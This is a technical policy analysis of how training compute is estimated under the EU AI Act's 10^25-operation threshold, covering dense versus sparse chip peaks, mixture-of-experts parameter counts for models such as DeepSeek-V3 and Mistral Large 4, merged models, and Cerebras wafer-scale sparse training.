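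The study's instructions for hardware estimates are harder to follow because its main text and annex can lead to different answers. According to the main text, the hardware method handles mixtures of experts "naturally", but fine-grained sparsity, such as Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, requires substituting the matching peak throughput. Under the annex, developers of sparse models should instead adjust utilisation to reflect actual compute use.

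Suppose an H100 in 2:4 mode executes 300 trillion operations per second and skips another 300 trillion. (Sparse weights alone cannot put all of a training step into this mode, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.) The developer can calculate the chip's rate in four ways:

| Peak, teraflop/s | Operations in the utilisation figure | Utilisation | Peak × utilisation, teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
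| 989 (dense) | 300 trillion executed | 30.3% | 300 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 300 trillion executed | 15.2% | 300 |
| 989 (dense) | 600 trillion dense-equivalent | 60.7% | 600 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 600 trillion dense-equivalent | 30.3% | 600 |

The peak cancels out, so it does not affect the final column. That column depends on whether the developer includes the skipped operations when it calculates utilisation.

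A developer that follows only the main text could break the study's own rule on zeros. The utilisation of 30.3% looks right for both peaks, because the chip runs at the same fraction of its capacity in either mode. But multiplying the sparse peak by 30.3% gives the dense-equivalent rate of 600 teraflop/s, and Erben and colleagues want to count only operations with non-zero weights. Adjusting utilisation to 15.2% corrects this. The advice in the study's annex is therefore safer, and a developer that follows it can use the dense peak throughout.

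The study's formula for frozen weights, which stay fixed during training, could also mislead a developer. Erben and colleagues count two operations for each "active" parameter plus four for every parameter in the model. Here "active" has to mean "not frozen", but a few lines earlier it means "used for this token". If the developer of the trillion-parameter mixture of experts put its 50 billion active parameters into this formula, it would get 8.2 × 10^25 operations for 20 trillion tokens, almost fourteen times the correct 6 × 10^24.

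The other passage concerns chips that run several processes at once in different number formats. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, a deliberately cautious choice that they accept may overestimate the total. For an H100 that trains at 16 bits and also runs inference at 8 bits, this means using the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit one. If the developer measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak, the estimate would be off by a factor of two, as it would be if sparse and dense peaks were confused.

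The study uses as its baseline the 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. According to Erben and colleagues, the guidance reflects a consensus among several leading developers but needs additions to cover "cumulative" compute as the EU uses the term. They also disagree with the Forum on some implementation questions, such as fixed reporting timelines.

### What the 30% margin can absorb

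The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is within 30% of the reported figure. The margin allows for the difficulty of getting precise figures, for instance before training has finished. The AI Office's draft was stricter about simplifications, presuming an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. The simple formula for Llama 3.1 405B differs from a detailed count by about 6%, so it would have fallen just outside that limit.

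Under the final rule, the true total must be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported one. Confusing the dense and sparse peaks of an H100 causes an error too large for this margin. If the true total is 8.3 × 10^24, a developer that confuses the peaks might report 1.7 × 10^25, which would be acceptable only if the true total were at least 1.2 × 10^25. If it made the opposite mistake, it would report 4.1 × 10^24, which would be acceptable only if the true total were at most 5.4 × 10^24.

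Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, it treats overestimates more leniently than underestimates:

| Mistake | Reported total divided by true total | Error as a share of the reported total |
|---|---|---|
| H100: sparse peak with utilisation against the dense peak | 2.00 | 50% |
| H100: dense peak with utilisation against the sparse peak | 0.50 | 100% |
| GB300: sparse 4-bit peak with utilisation against the dense peak | 1.33 | 25% |
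| Rubin: compressed 4-bit peak with utilisation against the dense peak | 1.43 | 30% |
| Any chip: counting a full repeated forward pass | 1.33 | 25% |

On the newest Nvidia chips, the sparse peak is less than twice the dense peak, so the Commission's 30% error margin can just cover the mistake of confusing the two. For Rubin, whose peaks are 50 petaflop/s sparse and 35 petaflop/s dense, this mistake uses up the entire margin and leaves none for uncertainty about running time or utilisation. The margin applies to the overall error, so developers cannot claim a separate 30% for each assumption.

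The margin also doesn't change the legal threshold. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below 10^25. The annex has no instructions for such cases. Presumably the developer's best single estimate determines whether the model meets the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to choose whichever defensible assumptions produce a lower figure.

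Erben and colleagues would require developers to report a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate and average them. In 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That difference is enough to exceed the 30% limit if the developer reports the lower estimate and the higher one is correct. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean of the two estimates, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean.

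Averaging two estimates does not correct the error if one of them uses the wrong peak. For the 4,000 H100s, suppose the parameter method gives the correct 8.3 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.7 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 1.2 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 1.1 × 10^25, both still above the threshold. It is more useful to compare the estimates first. If they differ by almost exactly a factor of two, the developer should check whether it confused the dense and sparse peaks.

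The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and method. For a hardware estimate, this record should state the peak, the number format and which operations the utilisation figure counts. A developer could also report the average operations per chip per second directly, which would remove the peak from the calculation. It would still have to state whether that rate includes operations on zeros that the chip skipped.

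The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, so it could add a rule for sparse models without changing the Act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26. That would put the run on 4,000 H100s safely below the threshold, even if its compute were calculated with the wrong peak. But the same mistake would still push a run of the same length on 40,000 H100s over the threshold, by raising its total from 8.3 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26.

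## A mixture-of-experts training run: DeepSeek-V3

The Commission's annex has no rule for mixture-of-experts models, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 changes by a factor of eighteen depending on whether all parameters are counted or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only these active parameters puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Counting all parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

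DeepSeek disclosed enough for outsiders to check both figures. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the two parameter counts, the amount of pre-training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip time (2.788 million hours). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 but the same peak rates at 8 and 16 bits.

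### How the router limits the work

In DeepSeek-V3, the experts replace the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A token goes through four steps.

1. The router multiplies the token's activations by one learned vector per expert and squeezes each result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small correction to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.
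3. The chosen experts process the token. So does any shared expert, which processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the outputs, weighting each chosen expert by its original score.

Suppose a layer has four experts, scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for a token, and runs two of them. Without corrections, it runs the first and third experts, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the fourth expert has been receiving too few tokens and has a correction of 0.2, its total of 0.7 exceeds the third expert's 0.6, so the layer runs the first and fourth experts instead, still two of the four.

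The cost of the forward pass through such a layer, per token, is:

operations = 2 × [(K + J) × w + E × d]

K is the number of chosen experts, J the number of shared experts, w the number of weights in one expert, E the number of experts the router can choose from, and d the length of the list of activations. Only the router's term, E × d, grows with the number of experts. With 128 experts of 40 million weights each, four chosen, one shared and d equal to 8,000, processing a token takes 402 million operations. Doubling the number of experts to 256 nearly doubles the stored weights, from 5.2 to 10.3 billion, but raises the operations per token to only 404 million.

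The router's term is not negligible when a model has a very large number of very small experts. *MoRE* (2026), a study of cheaper routers, includes a configuration with 1,792 experts, four of which are active per token. This configuration replaces the router's large matrix with a compressed one and uses the saved operations for more experts, keeping the active total the same.

In the backward pass, an expert that did not process a token needs no arithmetic for it either, hence the rule of six operations per active parameter. Every parameter still learns, because other tokens reach the other experts. A more exact way to write the total is to give each parameter its own number of tokens:

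C = 6 × (tokens processed by parameter 1 + tokens processed by parameter 2 + …)

In a dense model, every parameter processes all the training tokens. In DeepSeek-V3, the average parameter processed about 816 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, or one eighteenth. The all-parameter count treats every parameter as if it had processed the whole dataset.

### The count from parameters

The two calculations differ only in the number of parameters:

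- Active: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24
- All: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3's training compute exceeds the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model and is below the 10^26 threshold in the American and Korean laws, whether one counts active parameters or all parameters. Only the EU's systemic-risk threshold falls between the two counts. DeepSeek could have trained the same model on 45 trillion tokens before reaching that threshold if only active parameters are counted, but on just 2.5 trillion if all are.

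The lower figure leaves out the stages after pre-training and some computation within it, such as the length-dependent part of attention and the extra work of training the model to predict more than one token ahead. If the later stages ran at the same speed per chip as pre-training, adding them in proportion to their chip-hours brings the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. None of these omissions is likely to triple the count.

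Synthetic data could add more, since the EU's cumulative total includes the operations used to generate unpublished training data. DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability to V3 from its R1 series of models, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Generating text with 37 billion active parameters takes 74 billion operations per token, so making up the difference would take about 89 trillion generated tokens, six times the size of the pre-training dataset.

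*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at nearly the same total without using DeepSeek's token count. It applies the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. Its formulas predict 2.9 × 10^24 operations, close to what 37 billion active parameters would need for that many tokens. The total parameter count therefore helps predict how much data the model can use, while the active count predicts the number of operations. The paper also predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

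### The count from GPU-hours

An outsider who knew only the chip time could use the Commission's hardware formula, with the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples. The 2.788 million hours are 1.004 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Multiplying by half of each H800 peak gives three more totals:

| Basis | Operations | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | below |
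| Hours, dense 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10^24 | below |
| Hours, dense 8-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 | just below |
| Hours, sparse 8-bit peak | 2.0 × 10^25 | above |
| All parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | above |

The gap between the first two rows comes mostly from the assumed utilisation. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, so each chip averaged about 343 teraflop/s on operations with active parameters, which is 35% of the dense 16-bit peak rather than the assumed 50%. The remaining hours, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, add another 5%. The error doesn't matter to a regulator here, because both totals are well below the threshold. But a developer that reported 5.0 × 10^24 instead of the true 3.4 × 10^24 would be 31% off, just outside the Commission's 30% margin.

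The 8-bit row doubles the total again because an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek trained in a mixture of formats that included 8-bit, so the 8-bit peak is a natural choice, even though the chips did not work in 8 bits throughout. With that peak, an assumed utilisation of 50.4% would have put the model over the threshold, but 343 teraflop/s is only 17% of the peak.

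The sparse row has no justification. Researchers call mixtures of experts "sparse models", but this sparsity is different from the 2:4 pattern for which Nvidia lists a "sparse" peak. The router leaves out whole experts, while the matrices inside a chosen expert are dense, so the chip multiplies them at its ordinary rate.

DeepSeek's reported chip time also shows that the training run could not have performed the 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the all-parameter figure. To do so in the reported pre-training hours, each H800 would have needed to run at about 6,200 teraflop/s, more than three times its dense 8-bit peak and well above even its advertised sparse peak of 3,958. The hours are self-reported and could be wrong, but the true number would have to be at least three times higher for the hardware to have done the work.

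### Mistral Large 4

The same method shows how much training a 2026 model could undergo before it met the threshold. The French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, with 49 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Mistral (2026) now lists 52 billion active parameters and 1.05 trillion in total, plus a small separate component for images. Each layer has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the model's documentation.

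| Parameters counted | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 49 billion active (launch figure) | 34 trillion |
| 52 billion active (later figure) | 32 trillion |
| 1.05 trillion in total | 1.6 trillion |

Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens. If all parameters are counted, the model is almost certainly over the threshold, since much smaller projects already use more than the 1.6 trillion tokens needed to reach it. Instella-MoE, for example, was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). If only active parameters are counted, Mistral would have needed more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 to cross the threshold. With the same 14.8 trillion, pre-training would take about 4.6 × 10^24 operations.

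The known hardware details suggest the opposite. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. If each ran at 40% of the 2,500 teraflop/s that a GB200 reaches on dense 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would complete 10^25 operations in about 30 days. If the run lasted 54 days, as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training did on 2,048 chips, it would total 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The length of Mistral's run is not public, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

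Reinforcement learning also makes the parameter formula less useful. In this stage the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the results. A token that the model generates and then learns from takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. Tokens in discarded attempts still take two. None of these tokens appears in the pre-training dataset. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral's scientists attribute the model's fastest gains to this stage. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, adds that three more weeks of reinforcement learning followed the preview, and that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. If all 3,800 chips had averaged a tenth of their 16-bit peak for those three weeks, they would have performed another 1.7 × 10^24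 operations, which presumably count towards the EU total because they contributed to the model's capabilities.

Mistral Large 4 could therefore be on either side of the threshold even if everyone agrees to count active parameters. According to news.at, the company's documents do not give the model's classification under the AI Act. The classification matters because anyone can download the model's weights, and the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models do not cover models with systemic risk.

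### Which count follows capability

Legislators chose operations as a stand-in for capability, so one might prefer whichever count predicts capability better. DeepSeek-V3 looks like good evidence for counting all parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, it outperformed other open models and came close to leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o. Training Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 executed. If all parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3's total is 1.6 times Llama's.

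One pair of models proves little, though, since DeepSeek also had different data, newer methods and text from its own reasoning models to learn from. A wider comparison of open models from 2026 gives no support to either count. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists their scores on an index of benchmarks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

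| Model | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 320 billion | 18 billion | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 20–21 |
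| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |

Neither total nor active parameter count rises with the score. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro with a fifth of the total parameters and little more than a third of the active ones. The table omits training tokens, so it is not a direct test of operation counts, and seven models from five companies are a small sample. But it suggests that differences in data and post-training can easily outweigh differences in size.

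The last column shows how much the choice of count now matters. If Kimi K3 had been trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, its training would come to 9.2 × 10^24 operations counting only active parameters, just below the EU threshold, and 2.5 × 10^26 counting all parameters, above the American and Korean thresholds.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers train many models on the same data and vary only the experts. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, by Artetxe and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory in 2021, was an early large comparison of this kind. At modest amounts of compute, their mixtures of experts matched dense models that used about four times as many operations. The advantage shrank at larger scale, but their largest mixture, with 1.1 trillion parameters, still beat a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model that used a similar amount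 of compute.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* asks a sharper question, namely how many experts should stay idle if the number of training operations is fixed. Its researchers, most of them at Apple, define sparsity as the idle share of the experts:

S = (E − K) / E

A model that uses four of 128 experts has a sparsity of about 0.97. Researchers trained models of different sizes and sparsities at several fixed compute budgets, then fitted a smooth surface to the results to predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the same compute budget, a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens.

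At every budget they tried, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose, provided that the total size could grow. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. If memory limited the total size, there was a best level of sparsity below the maximum, and it was higher for larger models and lower for larger budgets. The study also proposes a formula for the loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

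N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1 − S is roughly the active share. The other letters are constants to fit from experiments. Total size, data and sparsity enter the formula separately, so no single product of parameters and tokens can capture all three. Two models can have different losses even with the same executed count or the same all-parameter count.

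For tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the loss predicted the results equally well at every level of sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss, perhaps because sparser models perform fewer operations per token when they answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Idle parameters seem to help a model more with knowledge than with reasoning, which would weaken the case for counting them in full.

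All this evidence comes from small runs. One of the budgets in *Parameters vs FLOPs* is 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold, and the paper warns that some of its findings may be artefacts of scale. The more recent *MoRE* experiments are also small, training each language model on about 40 billion tokens with four GPUs. *MoRE* also drops one training setting that seemed better at 500 million tokens but not at two billion. The finding that idle experts add something is well supported, but these experiments don't establish how much they add in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

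### Whether to keep the executed count

The executed count has the practical advantage that an inspector can compare it with machine time and electricity use. It also tracks cost. DeepSeek estimates that the official training run cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research.

The objection to counting only active parameters is that it lets stronger models stay below the threshold. If a mixture of experts does as well as a dense model trained with four times the operations, DeepSeek-V3 is equivalent to a dense run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations, yet it falls below the law's threshold. The European Commission's reasoning gives some support to this objection. The Commission prefers training compute partly because it combines the number of parameters and training examples in a single figure, "typically proportional" to their product. In a mixture of experts, compute is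 proportional to that product only if the share of active parameters stays fixed, and in the table above that share ranges from about 3% to 6%.

Multiplying the executed count by an efficiency factor could correct for this, but the right factor is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 crosses the threshold at any factor above about three, and the evidence does not settle whether its factor is two or five. The factor would also have to vary with scale, expert design and task, and each of these adjustments would be open to dispute. Counting all parameters is equivalent to using a factor of 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 35 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and no experiment supports factors anywhere near that large.

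A developer also cannot use this loophole to stay below 10^25 forever by adding experts. *Parameters vs FLOPs* finds that even sparse models have a best total size for a given compute budget, past which the extra parameters do not get enough training to be worth having. Memory limits the total too, since the developer has to store every expert.

A better answer to the objection is that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the number of parameters. Counting all parameters would bring in nearly every large mixture-of-experts model, including many well behind the leading models. The law has a remedy for overcounting too, since developers can contest a classification, but the Commission would have to sort out these models one by one. With designation, it can focus on the few low-compute models that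 turn out to be unusually capable.

Erben and colleagues advise using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time. A bias that affects all large models equally does no harm for that purpose, because the Commission can move the threshold. The bias is not quite uniform, because models differ in the share of their parameters that they activate, but a twofold difference between models is much easier to tolerate than an eighteenfold one. Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on extra computation when a model answers. Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning are a good example, and counting idle experts would not restore that link.

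### Experts from separately trained models

The experts in each model discussed so far were trained together in one run. A developer can also train several models separately, use their feed-forward networks as the experts of a new model, average the remaining weights, add a router and train the combined model further. The formula of six times active parameters times tokens then counts only the operations in this last stage, and the developer needs a rule for the earlier stages.

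Erben and colleagues would count the compute of the largest constituent model. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights. Suppose a developer combines eight models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, and then uses another 10^24 operations to train them jointly.

| How the eight models arose | Largest constituent plus joint training | All constituents plus joint training |
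|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Copied from one base that took 1.5 × 10^24, then specialised | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |

The two rules give opposite results for the independent models. The study's rule is easier to defend as a measure of capability, since eight models of moderate strength together don't match one trained with eight times the compute. But it is a weak legal test, because a developer could divide a large run among constituent models and count only one of them. The Commission's rule prevents this and fits the word "cumulative" better.

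The second row includes the base model's training only once, because it happened only once. Adding up the full training history of all eight copies would count the base eight times and bring the total back to 1.7 × 10^25. American officials ruled out such double counting in the export entry on model weights, and the EU should read its own rule the same way.

Averaging often adds so little training that the rule makes little difference. Instella-MoE's developers trained three variants on different data mixtures in a stage of roughly 100 billion tokens, then averaged their weights. Even if each variant used that many tokens, counting all three instead of one would add less than 3% to the total.

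*Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes a way to build new models by mixing the weights of existing mixture-of-experts models, with no further training. Its Chimera models combine DeepSeek-R1 with a later version of V3, both of which started from V3's pre-trained weights. Counting that shared pre-training once gives a Chimera model about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, plus those DeepSeek used to refine each parent. Counting it once per parent gives about 6.9 × 10^24, and a third parent from the same family would take the total past 10^25, although DeepSeek ran the pre-training only once.

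## Training with sparse weights on Cerebras wafers

When a router leaves out an expert, no chip does that expert's arithmetic, but an ordinary GPU still multiplies by zero weights unless they fit the 2:4 pattern. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate, designed its hardware to skip zero weights wherever they lie. A language model with three quarters of its weights at zero could take four times as many operations to train on GPUs as on Cerebras hardware. This difference could put the two runs on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

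Cerebras's advertised speeds are also hard to compare with those of other companies. Cerebras advertises a peak of 125 petaflop/s for its WSE-3 processor, but the chip's multipliers can probably execute only about an eighth of that.

### How the wafer skips a zero

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine. The third version, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres (57 times the area of an H100) and has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Each core has 48 kilobytes of that memory to itself and a router that connects it to its four neighbours.

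Cerebras explained the training procedure in a conference talk on the previous version, the WSE-2. The weights stay in an external memory unit and stream onto the wafer one layer at a time, while the activations stay in the cores. Each row of the weight matrix goes through these steps:

1. The sending hardware filters out the zeros, so they never travel.
2. Each remaining weight goes to a column of cores, in a packet with 16 bits of data and 16 bits of control information.
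3. The packet's arrival triggers the work. The core looks up which instruction belongs to that kind of packet and runs it.
4. The core multiplies the weight by each matching activation it holds, adds the products to its running sums and discards the weight.
5. After the last weight of the row, a command makes the cores add up their partial sums.

If a row contains the weights 0, 3, 0 and 1, only the 3 and the 1 reach the cores. With activations for 100 tokens, the row takes 200 MACs instead of 400.

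GPUs cannot easily do this because their memory is too slow. According to Cerebras, a conventional processor can often multiply about 100 times as fast as its memory supplies numbers, so it has to use each number about 100 times to stay busy. Dense matrix multiplication allows that much reuse, but multiplying one weight by a list of activations uses each activation only once, so the multipliers would be idle most of the time. The wafer's memory sits right beside each core and is fast enough to keep up.

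There is little published evidence that skipping zeros speeds up training in practice. *SPDF* (2023), a paper on sparse pre-training, plots the measured speed-up against the theoretical one for a single multiplication with a 12,000 by 12,000 matrix, the size of a layer in GPT-3, using data from a talk by a Cerebras engineer. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) has a similar plot for the newer CS-3, which houses a WSE-3. A single matrix product is a favourable test because a full training step also includes attention, normalisation and the weight updates.

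The software also lags behind the hardware. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) reports that Cerebras' interface to PyTorch, the standard library for programming neural networks, still stores a sparse matrix in full, with a mask marking the zeros. This wastes memory rather than arithmetic, but it led the researchers to write their own low-level code.

### How much of the 125 petaflop/s is dense

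The dense peak of such a processor is the number of cores, times the MACs each can perform per clock cycle, times two, times the clock rate. According to figures published by Cerebras, the WSE-2 has 850,000 cores, each capable of four 16-bit MACs per cycle, and runs at 1.1 GHz.

850,000 × 4 × 2 × 1.1 × 10^9 = 7.5 × 10^15

That is 7.5 petaflop/s, the same figure Gwennap reports in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) gives the advertised peak as 75 petaflop/s, labelled "sparse FP16". This is exactly ten times as high, which matches the gain from skipping zero weights if 90% of the weights are zero. Cerebras has also claimed a tenfold speed-up from weight sparsity.

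For the WSE-3, Cerebras' *Appendix* to its programming manual lists a doubled width of eight 16-bit MACs per cycle. For the missing clock rate, The Next Platform guessed a 5% increase, while The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites The Register's estimate of 1.4 GHz. The same article gives peaks of 250 petaflop/s sparse and 25 petaflop/s dense for the WSE-3 Turbo, a 2026 version that runs twice as fast. Halving the dense peak gives 12.5 petaflop/s for the standard WSE-3.

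| Basis for the WSE-3's dense peak | Clock, GHz | Petaflop/s | Share of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the Turbo's reported dense peak | 0.87 (implied) | 12.5 | 10% |
| Same clock as the WSE-2 | 1.1 | 15.8 | 13% |
| The Next Platform's guess | 1.16 | 16.6 | 13% |
| The Register's estimate | 1.4 | 20.2 | 16% |

These figures cannot all be right. Memory bandwidth gives a rough check on the clock rate, because it rises with the clock if each core moves the same number of bytes per cycle. Bandwidth per core is almost identical on the two processors, at about 23 gigabytes per second, so the WSE-3's clock is probably close to 1.1 GHz and its dense peak close to 16 petaflop/s. The 25 petaflop/s reported for the Turbo may be its sparse peak divided by ten. Cerebras could settle the matter by publishing the clock rate.

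Cerebras (2024) described the 125 petaflop/s as "peak AI performance" at launch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that the figure is sparse and that the company has disclosed no dense equivalent. The labelling has since improved a little. StorageReview shows that the specifications of the CS-4, a rack with three Turbo wafers, include a footnote saying that its 750 petaflop/s are sparse.

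A doubled Nvidia peak and a tenfold Cerebras peak are not comparable even though both companies call them sparse. In general, if a chip skips every zero without overhead and a fraction s of the weights is zero, its dense-equivalent rate is:

dense-equivalent rate = dense peak / (1 − s)

Dividing a WSE-3's dense peak of 15.8 petaflop/s by the share of weights that are not zero gives 32 petaflop/s at 50% sparsity, 63 at 75% and 158 at 90%. A buyer whose model is 75% sparse would therefore get at most about half the advertised figure.

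### Wafers under the US limits

US export rules use the dense peak to calculate a chip's TPP, but a whole wafer exceeds the thresholds whether the dense or sparse peak is used. The lowest estimate of its dense peak, 12.5 petaflop/s at 16 bits, gives a TPP of 200,000. That is 42 times the main threshold of 4,800 and more than nine times the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China. The sparse peak gives a TPP of 2 million.

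The export classification of a piece of the wafer could depend on whether dense or sparse operations are counted. The WSE-2 consists of 84 identical sections that Cerebras leaves joined. If the WSE-3 has the same layout and runs at 1.1 GHz, one section would have a dense TPP of about 3,000 and a performance density of 5.5. That would put it in paragraph b of the export entry, where exporters can use the notification procedure. At its sparse peak, the section would have a TPP of almost 24,000 and fall under the stricter paragraph a. The dense performance density is less than a third of an H100's because half of a Cerebras core is memory, which takes up area without adding TPP.

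The dense count would also have mattered for clusters under the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, which set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at dense peak. Cerebras advertised the WSE-3 in installations of up to 2,048 systems with a total of 256 exaflop/s, or 2.56 × 10^20 operations per second. The dense peak of an installation that size is about 3.2 × 10^19, which is below the threshold.

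### What RigL saves, and on what hardware

Skipping zeros helps only if a network still learns well with most of its weights missing. RigL, which Google researchers published in 2020, is one of the best-known methods for training such networks. It starts with zeros in random positions. Every hundred steps or so, it sets some of the smallest remaining weights to zero and activates the same number of missing weights, specifically those where a change would reduce the error most.

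In *Reproducibility Report Rigging the Lottery*, Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021) reimplemented the method and tested it on two image classifiers. The table shows some of their results, with operations given as a share of those needed to train the dense network.

| Network and images | Version of RigL | Weights at zero | Operations | Accuracy | Dense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-22-2, CIFAR-10 | basic | 90% | 10% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
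| WideResNet-22-2, CIFAR-10 | longer, uneven zeros | 80% | 70% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | basic | 90% | 10% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | longer, uneven zeros | 80% | 76% | 74.4% | 74.7% |

The basic version of sparse training saves 90% of the operations but loses two to three percentage points of accuracy. Coming within a fraction of a point of the dense network required training for twice as long and keeping more weights in some layers than in others, which eliminated most of the saving. Sparse training still achieves good accuracy for the number of operations it uses. On CIFAR-10, the sparse network reached 91.7%, while a small dense network with 11% of the original operations reached 89.0%.

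The operations column is a calculation. If a forward pass takes f_d operations in the dense network and f_s in the sparse one, a dense training step takes 3 × f_d. RigL needs the error signal for the missing weights only when it moves the zeros, so with ΔT steps between moves the average step takes:

(3 × ΔT × f_s + 2 × f_s + f_d) / (ΔT + 1)

With 90% zeros and a move every 100 steps, this comes to 0.309 × f_d, or 10.3% of the dense figure.

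The formula assumes hardware that skips every zero, which Sundar and Dwaraknath did not have. They simulated sparsity with masks on GTX 1080 graphics cards, and they list RigL's running time as 1.0 times that of the dense network. The cards therefore appear to have performed all the operations that the formula leaves out. When the researchers removed whole channels instead of single weights, the running time fell to 10% of the dense network's, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 87.0%, below even that of the small dense network.

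Another result shows that the number of zeros in a finished network is a poor guide to how much compute its training took. In gradual pruning, a network starts dense and loses weights during training. One network pruned this way needed 13% of the operations a dense network would use to classify an image, but its training took 32% of the operations of dense training. An inspector who looked only at the final weights would underestimate the training compute by more than half.

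### Sparse language models

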